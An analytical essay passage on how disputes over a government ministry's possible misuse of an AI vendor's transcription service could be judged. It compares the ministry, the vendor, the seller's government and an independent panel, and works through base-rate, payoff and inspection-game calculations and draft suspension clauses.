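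A state-controlled party can still refuse to obey a board's decision. In November 2008 a board ordered Perusahaan Gas Negara, Indonesia's state-controlled gas company, to pay a pipeline contractor about $17 million. The company objected and did not pay. The contractor went through two arbitrations and several court cases before Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld an order for payment in May 2015. FIDIC's 2017 contract forms let the winner go straight to arbitration if the other party doesn't comply, which should help.

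An AI vendor that runs its own servers can act on the board's ruling more easily than the contractor could, because it does not need a court's help.

The bigger difference is that a contractor can refund a payment with interest if arbitrators later overturn the board's decision, but the ministry can't undo three months of transcribing its residents' phone calls. So 84 days is too long unless transcription stays off in the meantime, and if it does stay off, an innocent ministry needs an answer much sooner. The regular visits are the part most worth copying, because a board that had seen the ministry's court archive in March would not need a hearing in June to find out whether it exists.

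### Accountants and inspectors who answer one question

In *expert determination*, the parties give one defined question to an independent specialist, whose answer binds them. Buyers and sellers of companies use it to settle the value of the stock in a warehouse, and oil traders use it to test a cargo. There is often no hearing, and the expert relies on their own knowledge as well as what the parties send in.

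English courts rarely interfere with an expert's decision. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that an expert's honest answer to the question set in the contract binds the parties even if it is mistaken. But the expert has to follow the contract's instructions. In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), the contract specified a method for measuring the density of a cargo of gasoil, and the inspectors used a newer, more accurate one. The court held that their finding was not binding.

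An expert is well suited to decide whether the ministry stayed under the redrafted clause's limit of 200 residents, provided that the contract also says how to count them. For example, it would need to say whether a caller who uses two phones counts once or twice, and whether someone who says only "wrong number" counts at all. Because of *Veba*, a ministry that dislikes the result will look for a departure from the instructions.

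An expert is much less suited to deciding what "mass surveillance" means or whether a witness is lying. There is no cross-examination and usually no appeal on the merits, and the expert has only the powers that the contract grants. The contract could have an engineer count the residents and a board decide everything else.

### The panel that was to verify artificial general intelligence

One AI contract has already named an independent panel, though for a question about money. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019, and their partnership depended on when OpenAI reached *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

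At first, OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when the company had attained AGI, which Microsoft's licences would not cover, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide 'when we've attained AGI'* explains. OpenAI was therefore the only judge of a vague condition worth billions, even though it had an interest in the outcome.

In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly added a test called "sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits due to investors, which came to $92 billion for Microsoft at the time. The AI only had to be capable of earning the money, and Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding whether it was. Despite the specific figure, someone would still have to forecast profits from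 an AI that didn't exist when the test was added.

Under the agreement with Microsoft that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a new "independent expert panel" would then verify the declaration. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 regardless of the panel's decision. As a result, much less depended on the declaration than before.

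The announcement answered none of the five questions about designing a judge. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* found no clear definition of AGI, no criteria for the panel and no indication of who would sit on it. The private contract may have included more detail. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist said they aimed to build an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point, so an expert could not verify the result until OpenAI had written the definition.

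In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) now pays Microsoft its revenue share through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence through 2032 is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention the panel. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, concludes that the clause is dead. This is probably right, although neither company has said so in those words.

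The two companies replaced the panel with dates six months after they announced it. That was sensible for them, because both mainly wanted to know how long the payments would last, and a fixed date settles that better than any expert could. A ban on surveillance can't be replaced with a date. The episode is still a warning against appointing a judge to make up for a vague condition, because even an entirely independent panel would have had to invent its own test.

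### Who could judge secret evidence

The Determinations Committees may use only information that is public or that they can publish. Linklaters accepts that a default may therefore occur without anyone being able to prove it to the committees. Linklaters considered letting a law firm read confidential loan papers and certify what they contained, but everyone would then depend on one firm's judgement, with no way to challenge it and no full statement of reasons. A panel that reads the ministry's classified files has the same problem.

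Three kinds of people might be trusted with the files.

| Candidate | Independence from the ministry | Access to its secrets | Power to order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector general | Partial, as a watchdog inside the government | Broad, with exceptions | None, only recommendations |
| A judge who approves surveillance | Strong | What the agency submits | Yes, for surveillance that needs approval |
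| A private arbitrator with a security clearance | Strong, but the state controls the clearance | What the ministry agrees to show | Whatever the contract gives |

American inspectors general can read nearly everything their agencies hold, but the Secretary of Defense can block an inquiry into intelligence or operational plans on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. Inspectors can also lose their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors.

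Judges have the best record of stopping violations. In 2011 John Bates, who then presided over the US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance, learned that the National Security Agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He held that its procedures were unlawful, and the agency changed them. But the court had been approving the programme for several years based on an inaccurate description, because it relied on the agency for the facts. Such a judge also sees only surveillance that legally requires approval. If the ministry buys location records from a data broker, it may never need a judge's approval, and the judge has no authority to enforce a contract that forbids the purchase.

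A private arbitrator can enforce the contract, and the parties can give the arbitrator any power they like. But the government grants the arbitrator's security clearance and can revoke it. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), American tribunals have generally not second-guessed such decisions. Even with a clearance, the arbitrator can see a particular file only if the agency accepts that they need it. Most people with the right clearance are probably former officials, some of whom would like to work for the government again.

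A combination would be stronger than any of the three alone. A retired surveillance judge could chair a private panel, and the ministry's own inspectorate could fetch the records the panel asks for. The judge would provide independence, the inspectorate would provide access, and the contract would provide the power to stop the service. Before signing, the ministry should have to agree that the panel members need to see the logs, and to replace within a week any member whose clearance it withdraws.

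The vendor also needs a representative in any closed session with the ministry. ISDA's rules forbid outside reviewers to speak with one side's advocate unless the other side has a chance to take part, and a closed session with the ministry would break that rule. Since the 1990s, Britain has handled this problem by appointing *special advocates*, security-cleared barristers who represent a person in hearings the person can't attend. Once they have read the secret material, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. The vendor's advocate could test the ministry's account of the court archive but would generally need permission to ask the vendor's engineers whether it made technical sense. A security-cleared engineer on the panel would partly make up for that.

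If the ministry still withholds the files, the panel needs a rule for what happens next. Without one, a court might leave both sides where they stood, as in *General Dynamics v. United States*.

### Will a state let outsiders rule on its operations?

Many officials would say that using independent panels is pointless. A government can accept a private panel's ruling on the price of concrete, but intelligence and defence are core functions of the state, and it won't ask outsiders for permission to carry them out. Plenty of evidence supports this view. Italy's agencies would not let Paragon check one number in their logs. When a World Trade Organization panel ruled in December 2022 that American steel tariffs broke trade rules, the United States replied that the organisation had no authority to review its national security decisions, and it kept the tariffs.

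The best answer is to have the panel decide only whether the vendor may stop serving the ministry. The panel would not rule on whether the ministry's programme is lawful, wise or necessary, and it could not order the ministry to do anything. The ministry could carry on with its own staff or another supplier.

The Determinations Committees show that this distinction can work. In March 2012 a group of private banks and funds ruled on what Greece had done to its creditors. They did not ask whether Greece had been entitled to do it, and their ruling cost Greece nothing directly. They decided who owed money to whom under private contracts, and so no one had to settle whether bankers may judge a state. (Greece had not agreed to the process, but it didn't have to cooperate with it either, since the facts were public.)

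In the ministry's contract, the narrow version might read:

> 1. Within 30 days of signature, [appointing body] gives the parties a list of nine people with the necessary clearance. Each party may strike out three. The appointing body draws three of the rest at random, and they serve for the life of the contract.
> 2. Each party pays half the panel's annual fee in advance.
> 3. The panel may visit the Ministry twice a year and may ask for any log of the service.
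> 4. If the Vendor suspends a function, or asks whether it may, the panel decides within 14 days whether this contract permits the suspension. The Vendor must name the function, the dates and the limit it believes the Ministry has exceeded.
> 5. The panel does not decide whether the Ministry acted lawfully, and neither party may use its ruling as evidence on that question.
> 6. The ruling binds at once. Either party may challenge it in arbitration within 28 days, but must comply in the meantime.

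The fourth paragraph calls for particulars because the lack of them has caused problems for the Determinations Committees. In May 2023 someone asked the European committee "Has a Bankruptcy Credit Event occurred with respect to Credit Suisse Group AG?", and the rules allow requests about as general as that. A ministry can't answer such a question without opening all its records.

Under the first paragraph, the two sides can strike at most six names between them, so three always remain. But the clearance requirement lets the government decide who gets onto the list of nine, and no contract wording can entirely remove that power.

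Even the narrower question of whether the vendor may stop can require the panel to find out whose calls the ministry transcribed. A hostile intelligence service would learn a good deal from a ruling that said only "may suspend". The fifth paragraph can keep the ruling out of court, but it can't stop newspapers from reporting it. The panel could delay publication, but the ministry's users would notice on the first morning that transcription had stopped.

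It also fails when the ministry has only one model that is good enough, or would need six months to replace it, because permission for the vendor to leave is then in practice an order to stop the operation. Hegseth said he would not let any vendor hold a veto, and he would be right to call this a veto. The panel's remit is narrow only when the customer has a working alternative, and that customer also loses least when the vendor leaves.

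At the other extreme, the ruling may have no effect if the model runs on the ministry's own machines or the government compels the vendor to keep supplying it.

Someone also has to refer the question to the panel. Under the 2025 agreement, the panel could verify AGI only after OpenAI had declared it. OpenAI had a financial reason to do so, while the vendor in the ministry's case has a financial reason not to ask. The contract could let a data protection authority refer the question instead, but then the panel would be investigating the ministry at a third party's request, and the ministry could fairly object that the process was no longer about whether its supplier may leave.

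## How sure to be before suspending

Whoever judges the ministry has to act before anyone is certain whether the jump in transcription comes from bulk listening or from a court archive. The judge needs an estimate of how likely a violation is, and a rule for how likely it must be before the service stops. Good figures for government customers don't seem to exist, so all the numbers given here for the ministry and its vendor are invented.

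### What one flag proves

Suppose that in any month 2% of workloads like the ministry's are violations. The vendor's monitor flags 80% of the violations and 5% of the innocent workloads. Out of 10,000 workloads, 200 are violations, and the monitor flags 160 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 innocent ones. So when it flags the ministry, the chance of a violation is 160 in 650, or about 25%. The formula used earlier for a customer that refuses inspection, known as Bayes' rule, gives the same result:

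0.02 × 0.8 / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25

Many people would guess a much higher number because they forget how rare violations are, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, because of this fallacy, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that detect computer break-ins. The same is true of the ministry's monitor. Catching every violation instead of 80% would raise the chance that a flagged workload is a violation to only 29%, while flagging 1% of innocent workloads instead of 5% would raise it to 62%.

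If a second flag is independent of the first and has the same error rates, the workloads flagged twice will include 128 violations and about 25 innocent workloads. The probability that a flagged workload is a violation then rises to 84%.

Two signals from the ministry's own records are rarely independent, though. Digitising a court archive increases the hours of audio, the storage and the number of different speakers all at once. Suppose that 60% of the innocent workloads that set off the volume alarm also set off a storage alarm, and that 90% of the violations do. The second flag then raises the probability only from 25% to 33%. The ministry can also distort several signals together. If it labels phone calls as court hearings, every measure that relies on the labels will be wrong in the same direction. A warning from a phone company or a leak to a newspaper comes from somewhere else, so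 it counts for more. (Two newspapers that talked to the same official count as one.)

The 2% is the least certain of these numbers. If the true share is 0.5%, one flag means a 7% chance of a violation, and if it is 10%, one flag means a 64% chance. Past enforcement records don't establish the true share. In American checks on exported arms, for example, the rate of unfavourable results varies widely from year to year, and few of those results concern misuse. In 2025 the rate rose from 16.7% to 50% in South and Central Asia and fell from 41.4% to 22% in Europe, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

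Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the company's own figures for January to June 2026, which are 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. Almost 11% of appeals succeeded, compared with about 3% in the previous half-year. These figures are some evidence of how often a banned user who appeals is innocent, but they don't measure how often the detectors flag innocent accounts, and hardly any of these users can be ministries.

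Writing "a probability of 60%" into the contract would be a mistake, because the parties would argue over a difference of two percentage points. They could instead agree on which signals count and how many must come from sources the ministry doesn't control.

### When the vendor prefers to keep the service on

Suppose the vendor thinks the probability of a violation is *p*. If it suspends the ministry's service, it loses revenue *R*. If there was a violation, it also gains a benefit *B*, such as a better reputation and fewer staff resignations. If there wasn't, it bears an added cost *L*, such as damages. If it keeps the service on and there was a violation, it can expect to forfeit *F*.

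| | Real violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor suspends | *B* − *R* | −*R* − *L* |
| Vendor keeps the service on | −*F* | 0 |

A vendor that cares only about these payoffs suspends when

*p*(*B* − *R*) − (1 − *p*)(*R* + *L*) > −*pF*

which rearranges to

*p* > (*R* + *L*) / (*B* + *F* + *L*)

Suppose *R* is 200, *L* is 100, *B* is 150 and *F* is 0. The threshold is then 300/250, or 120%. No probability can exceed 100%, so the vendor never suspends, however strong the evidence.

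If the vendor forfeits 250 for ignoring a real breach, the threshold falls to 300/500, or 60%. Two independent flags are enough to pass it, but one is not. This assumes that somebody always discovers the ignored breach. If that happens only half the time, *F* counts as 125 and the threshold rises to 80%, which two independent flags barely exceed.

*F* might come from a bond, a fine or a lawsuit, and investors can add to it. In a Microsoft shareholder proposal, IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice organisation, complains that The Guardian found the Israeli unit's misuse and that the company's own human rights checks did not. A proposal like this causes the company some embarrassment, but the damage is probably far smaller than the revenue from a large government account.

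Protecting the vendor from damages lowers how sure it must be before suspending, but doesn't persuade a vendor that would otherwise never suspend. If the contract reduces *L* to zero, the threshold with *F* = 250 falls from 60% to 50%. But if *F* is zero, the vendor still never suspends, because it would lose 200 in revenue to gain 150. The vendor would only ever suspend if *F* is greater than *R* − *B*, and this condition doesn't depend on *L*.

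Suspending a single workload changes the result much more. If the vendor stops only the suspicious transcription, *R* might be 20 and *L* 10. With *B* still 150 and *F* zero, the threshold is 30/160, or about 19%. One flag at 25% is then enough for the vendor to suspend, even without the threat of a penalty.

Keeping *B* at 150 assumes that a vendor gets as much credit for a partial stop as for a full one, which is generous. When Microsoft disabled some services for one unit, campaigners objected that the rest continued, so a vendor may get less credit for a partial stop. If it gets half as much, the threshold rises to 35% and the vendor waits for more evidence.

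A vendor might want to suspend when it thinks a violation is only 25% likely, but its contract may require that it "reasonably believes" there is a violation, and it is hard to reasonably believe something that is probably false. Lawyers generally treat *suspicion* as a lower standard than belief, so a clause that lets the vendor stop one workload "on reasonable grounds to suspect" a forbidden use would fit a 25% threshold better.

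### The public's threshold

The vendor's formula leaves out the people in the recordings, and everybody who relies on the ministry's lawful work. Let *H* be the harm to residents that a correct suspension would prevent, and *W* the harm from cutting off an innocent operation. The public is better off with a suspension when *pH* exceeds (1 − *p*)*W*, or

*p* > *W* / (*H* + *W*)

The vendor's revenue isn't in this formula because it is mostly a transfer. The vendor loses what the ministry saves.

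Suppose *H* is 600. If suspending the whole account by mistake would do harm of 400, the public's threshold is 40%. If the vendor stops only the suspicious transcription and the emergency line stays on, *W* might be 30, and the threshold is about 5%. (Cutting off an emergency line hurts callers even when the ministry is guilty, so for a stop of the whole account that harm should be subtracted from *H* as well.)

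In this example the public would want the vendor to act sooner than the vendor would choose to. The drafters can work out what forfeit would close the gap. For a threshold of *t*, the vendor's formula gives

*F* = (*R* + *L*)/*t* − *B* − *L*

To lower the vendor's threshold for suspending the whole account to 40%, *F* must be 500, or 1,000 if only half of missed breaches are discovered.

The vendor's threshold can also be lower than the public's. If hospitals used the ministry's account to transcribe emergency consultations, *W* might be 2,000 and the public's threshold 77%. A vendor with a threshold of 60% would then stop too early, and raising its forfeit would make it stop even earlier.

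These formulas start from a suspicion that has already arisen, but the ministry also knows the rule in advance and adjusts to it. Kaplow (2011), in *Burden of Proof*, asks how strong evidence should be to make society as well off as possible. In basic settings, he finds a trade-off between deterring harmful acts and "chilling" useful ones, meaning that people avoid them for fear of a mistaken penalty. If one flag can stop transcription, the ministry may never digitise its court archive, and no record of suspensions would show that loss.

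Kaplow also concludes that the best standard has little to do with the usual legal ones, such as "more likely than not". In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, he finds important differences between watching for harmful acts, investigating a particular act that somebody has noticed, and auditing acts at random. The ministry's contract could involve all three, with the monitor watching for harmful acts, a newspaper report prompting an investigation, and a sample of the logs serving as a random audit. A single standard of proof would therefore probably be wrong for at least two of them.

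### How often to inspect

Deterrence can also be calculated. Say the ministry gains *G* from a surveillance programme that nobody finds, and loses *P* if somebody does. An inspection happens with probability *q* and finds an existing violation with probability *d*. The programme is a bad bet for the ministry when

*qdP* > (1 − *qd*)*G*, that is, *qd* > *G* / (*G* + *P*)

If *G* is 1 and *P* is 3, *qd* must exceed 25%, so an inspection that finds 80% of violations has to happen more than about 31% of the time.

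This is a simple *inspection game*. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces this type of model to arms control in the 1960s, and *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for a state that has signed a disarmament treaty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and finds 80% of the faults in the ones it checks. The chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three annual audits. A programme that ends within a year faces only one audit, so the higher figure offers little reassurance to the ministry's residents.

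The 31% depends on several assumptions, and most of them are kind to the vendor.

First, the ministry loses its gain if it is caught. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) uses a version in which the offender keeps the gain but also pays the penalty. The condition then becomes *qd* > *G*/*P*, and *q* has to exceed 42%. This version fits the ministry better if it can keep the transcripts, which is another reason to make it delete them.

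Discovery also has to lead to a penalty. If the vendor suspends in only half of the cases that the inspector finds, *d* is effectively 40%, and *q* must exceed 62%. If the vendor's own threshold for suspending is above 100%, it never suspends, so no amount of inspection deters anyone.

*P* may be small, too. A ministry that can move its recordings to another vendor within a week doesn't lose three times what it gains. If *P* is 0.5, inspections have to happen 83% of the time, and if the ministry also keeps the transcripts, even constant inspection isn't enough.

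False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a ministry that obeys the rule can still be punished. Avenhaus includes this in his treaty model. If an inspection condemns an innocent ministry 30% of the time and the penalty is the same, the required *q* rises from 31% to about 43%. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it rises only to 33%.

### Why the inspector should not choose the day

If inspections cost money, an inspector who expects the ministry to behave will skip them, and a ministry that expects no inspection won't behave. In the standard solution, both sides act at random. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that offenders then break the rule at a rate of *k*/*r*, where *k* is the cost of an inspection and *r* is the inspector's reward for catching someone. Doubling the penalty halves the number of inspections but doesn't change the number of violations, because the penalty isn't in that formula.

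People don't behave quite as the theory predicts. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies inspection games to the oversight of AI systems, reports laboratory experiments in which higher punishments did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to the punishments more than predicted. Ishikawa and Fontanari also find that high penalties suppress crime in simulations where a limited number of people copy their more successful peers. One ministry and one vendor have few peers to copy, so the simulations are weak support for relying on a large penalty here, and the experiments are better support.

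A contract can avoid the problem by taking the choice away from the inspector. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, let the inspector announce the odds of an inspection in advance. In Avenhaus's model, a credible announcement leads the inspected party to behave legally. The announcement must give the odds but not the dates. Avenhaus discusses Munich's public transport, where ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. He suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers often recognised them before they could check anyone.

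von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies an inspector with a fixed number of visits that the other side can count. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side acts legally "as long as inspections remain". After the last visit it can do what it likes. A clause that allows inspections "up to four times a year" has exactly this flaw. If the fourth comes in June, the ministry has six months without any.

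The contract could instead have an outsider draw a number each month, with a 32% chance of an inspection. That averages just under four inspections a year, slightly above the required rate, and the ministry can never be sure that a month will pass without one. It might have seven in an unlucky year, which it will dislike, so the drafters could offer it a discount for each inspection beyond four.

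Deterrence depends on how soon inspectors detect a violation, as well as how likely they are to detect it. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, quote the aim of nuclear inspections as deterrence "by the risk of early detection". A surveillance programme that needs a year of calls to be useful is worth much less if the inspector arrives in the first month. Most inspectors would arrive too late to interrupt a programme that needs only a week of calls, for example before an election.

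### The case day by day

Suppose the ministry starts sending 40,000 recordings a day, half of which are residents' phone calls. The monitor flags the account on day 1.

**The ministry judges.** The vendor writes to the ministry's legal department, which can open every recording and knows more than any other judge could. The department takes 30 days to reply that the work is a lawful archive project. By then the model has transcribed 1.2 million recordings, and it keeps transcribing. If the recordings were court hearings, the department could have established that in an afternoon. Other bodies in the customer's state can also be slow to judge. Italy's parliamentary committee published its conclusion about four months after WhatsApp warned a journalist about spyware.

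**The vendor judges.** If it can stop one workload, it revokes the transcription key on day 1, because the probability of 25% is above the 19% threshold. By then the ministry has processed at most 40,000 recordings. If the vendor can only suspend the whole account, it waits. On day 30 a telephone engineer talks to a newspaper, which raises the probability to 84%, and the vendor suspends the account the next day.

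Waiting before suspending can be reasonable. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when real intruders are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes rules based on how long to wait. But a newspaper report on day 30 is lucky, and a real vendor would probably want to investigate it before suspending. Microsoft took 50 days from The Guardian's article to the suspension Smith announced.

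**The seller's government judges.** The vendor reports the flag on day 3, and on day 6 officials give the ministry 14 days' notice. They inspect on day 20 and have 30 days to decide. If they don't decide in time, the service shuts off on day 50, after two million recordings. Without a deadline, the case could wait in a backlog. Common Dreams cites a Washington Post story about a classified report by the State Department's inspector general. American officials told the Post that "many hundreds" of possible Israeli violations of the Leahy laws would probably take years to review.

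**An independent panel judges.** The vendor revokes the transcription key on day 1, and the panel has 14 days to uphold or reverse the decision. The panel draws ten recordings at random. If half the recordings are phone calls, the chance that all ten are court hearings is less than one in a thousand, so even this small sample is nearly enough to establish the facts. If the vendor instead asks first and keeps the service on, the ministry transcribes another 560,000 recordings while the panel decides. The panel hears a case only if the vendor chooses to bring one.

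| Judge | Evidence available | Time to a decision | Service meanwhile | Likeliest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Everything, including the recordings | An afternoon if innocent, 30 days if not | On | Clears a real violation |
| Vendor | Usage figures, flags, press reports and the ministry's answers | Same day for one workload, about a month for the account | On until the vendor decides | Stops an innocent workload, or spares a valuable account |
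| Seller's government | Records that its inspectors choose, and its own intelligence | 50 days with a deadline, perhaps years without | On until the decision or the deadline | Leaves an ally's case open |
| Panel | A random sample of recordings, and both sides' arguments | 14 days | Off if the vendor suspends first, on if it asks first | Never hears the case |

The vendor is the fastest judge of one workload and the panel is the most accurate, so it makes sense to use them in that order and to ask for more proof as the stop gets bigger:

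> 1. The Vendor may suspend a function for up to 14 days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the Ministry is using that function for a forbidden purpose. One flag from the agreed monitor is enough. The Vendor may not use this paragraph twice on the same facts.
> 2. To suspend the function for longer, or to suspend any other function, the Vendor must reasonably believe that the forbidden use is taking place. Its evidence must include a source that the Ministry does not control.
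> 3. The Vendor may terminate the contract for a forbidden use only if the panel finds that the use more likely than not occurred.

For the second paragraph, the panel's own sample would count as a source outside the ministry's control, provided that the panel picks the recordings.

An innocent ministry has good reason to object to the first paragraph, because the monitor flags 5% of innocent workloads every month. If flags are independent from month to month, a ministry with one workload has a 46% chance of at least one false flag in a year, and a ministry with ten workloads can expect six. Few governments would buy a service that might lose a function for two weeks every other month. If the monitor's monthly false alarm rate were 1%, the chance for a ministry with one workload would fall to 11%.

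A short delay would help and have fewer drawbacks. If the vendor had to give the ministry 48 hours to explain itself, a ministry with a court archive could send the catalogue and a few sample recordings, and most false flags would never lead to a suspension. But a ministry that was eavesdropping on its residents would process another 80,000 recordings in that time.
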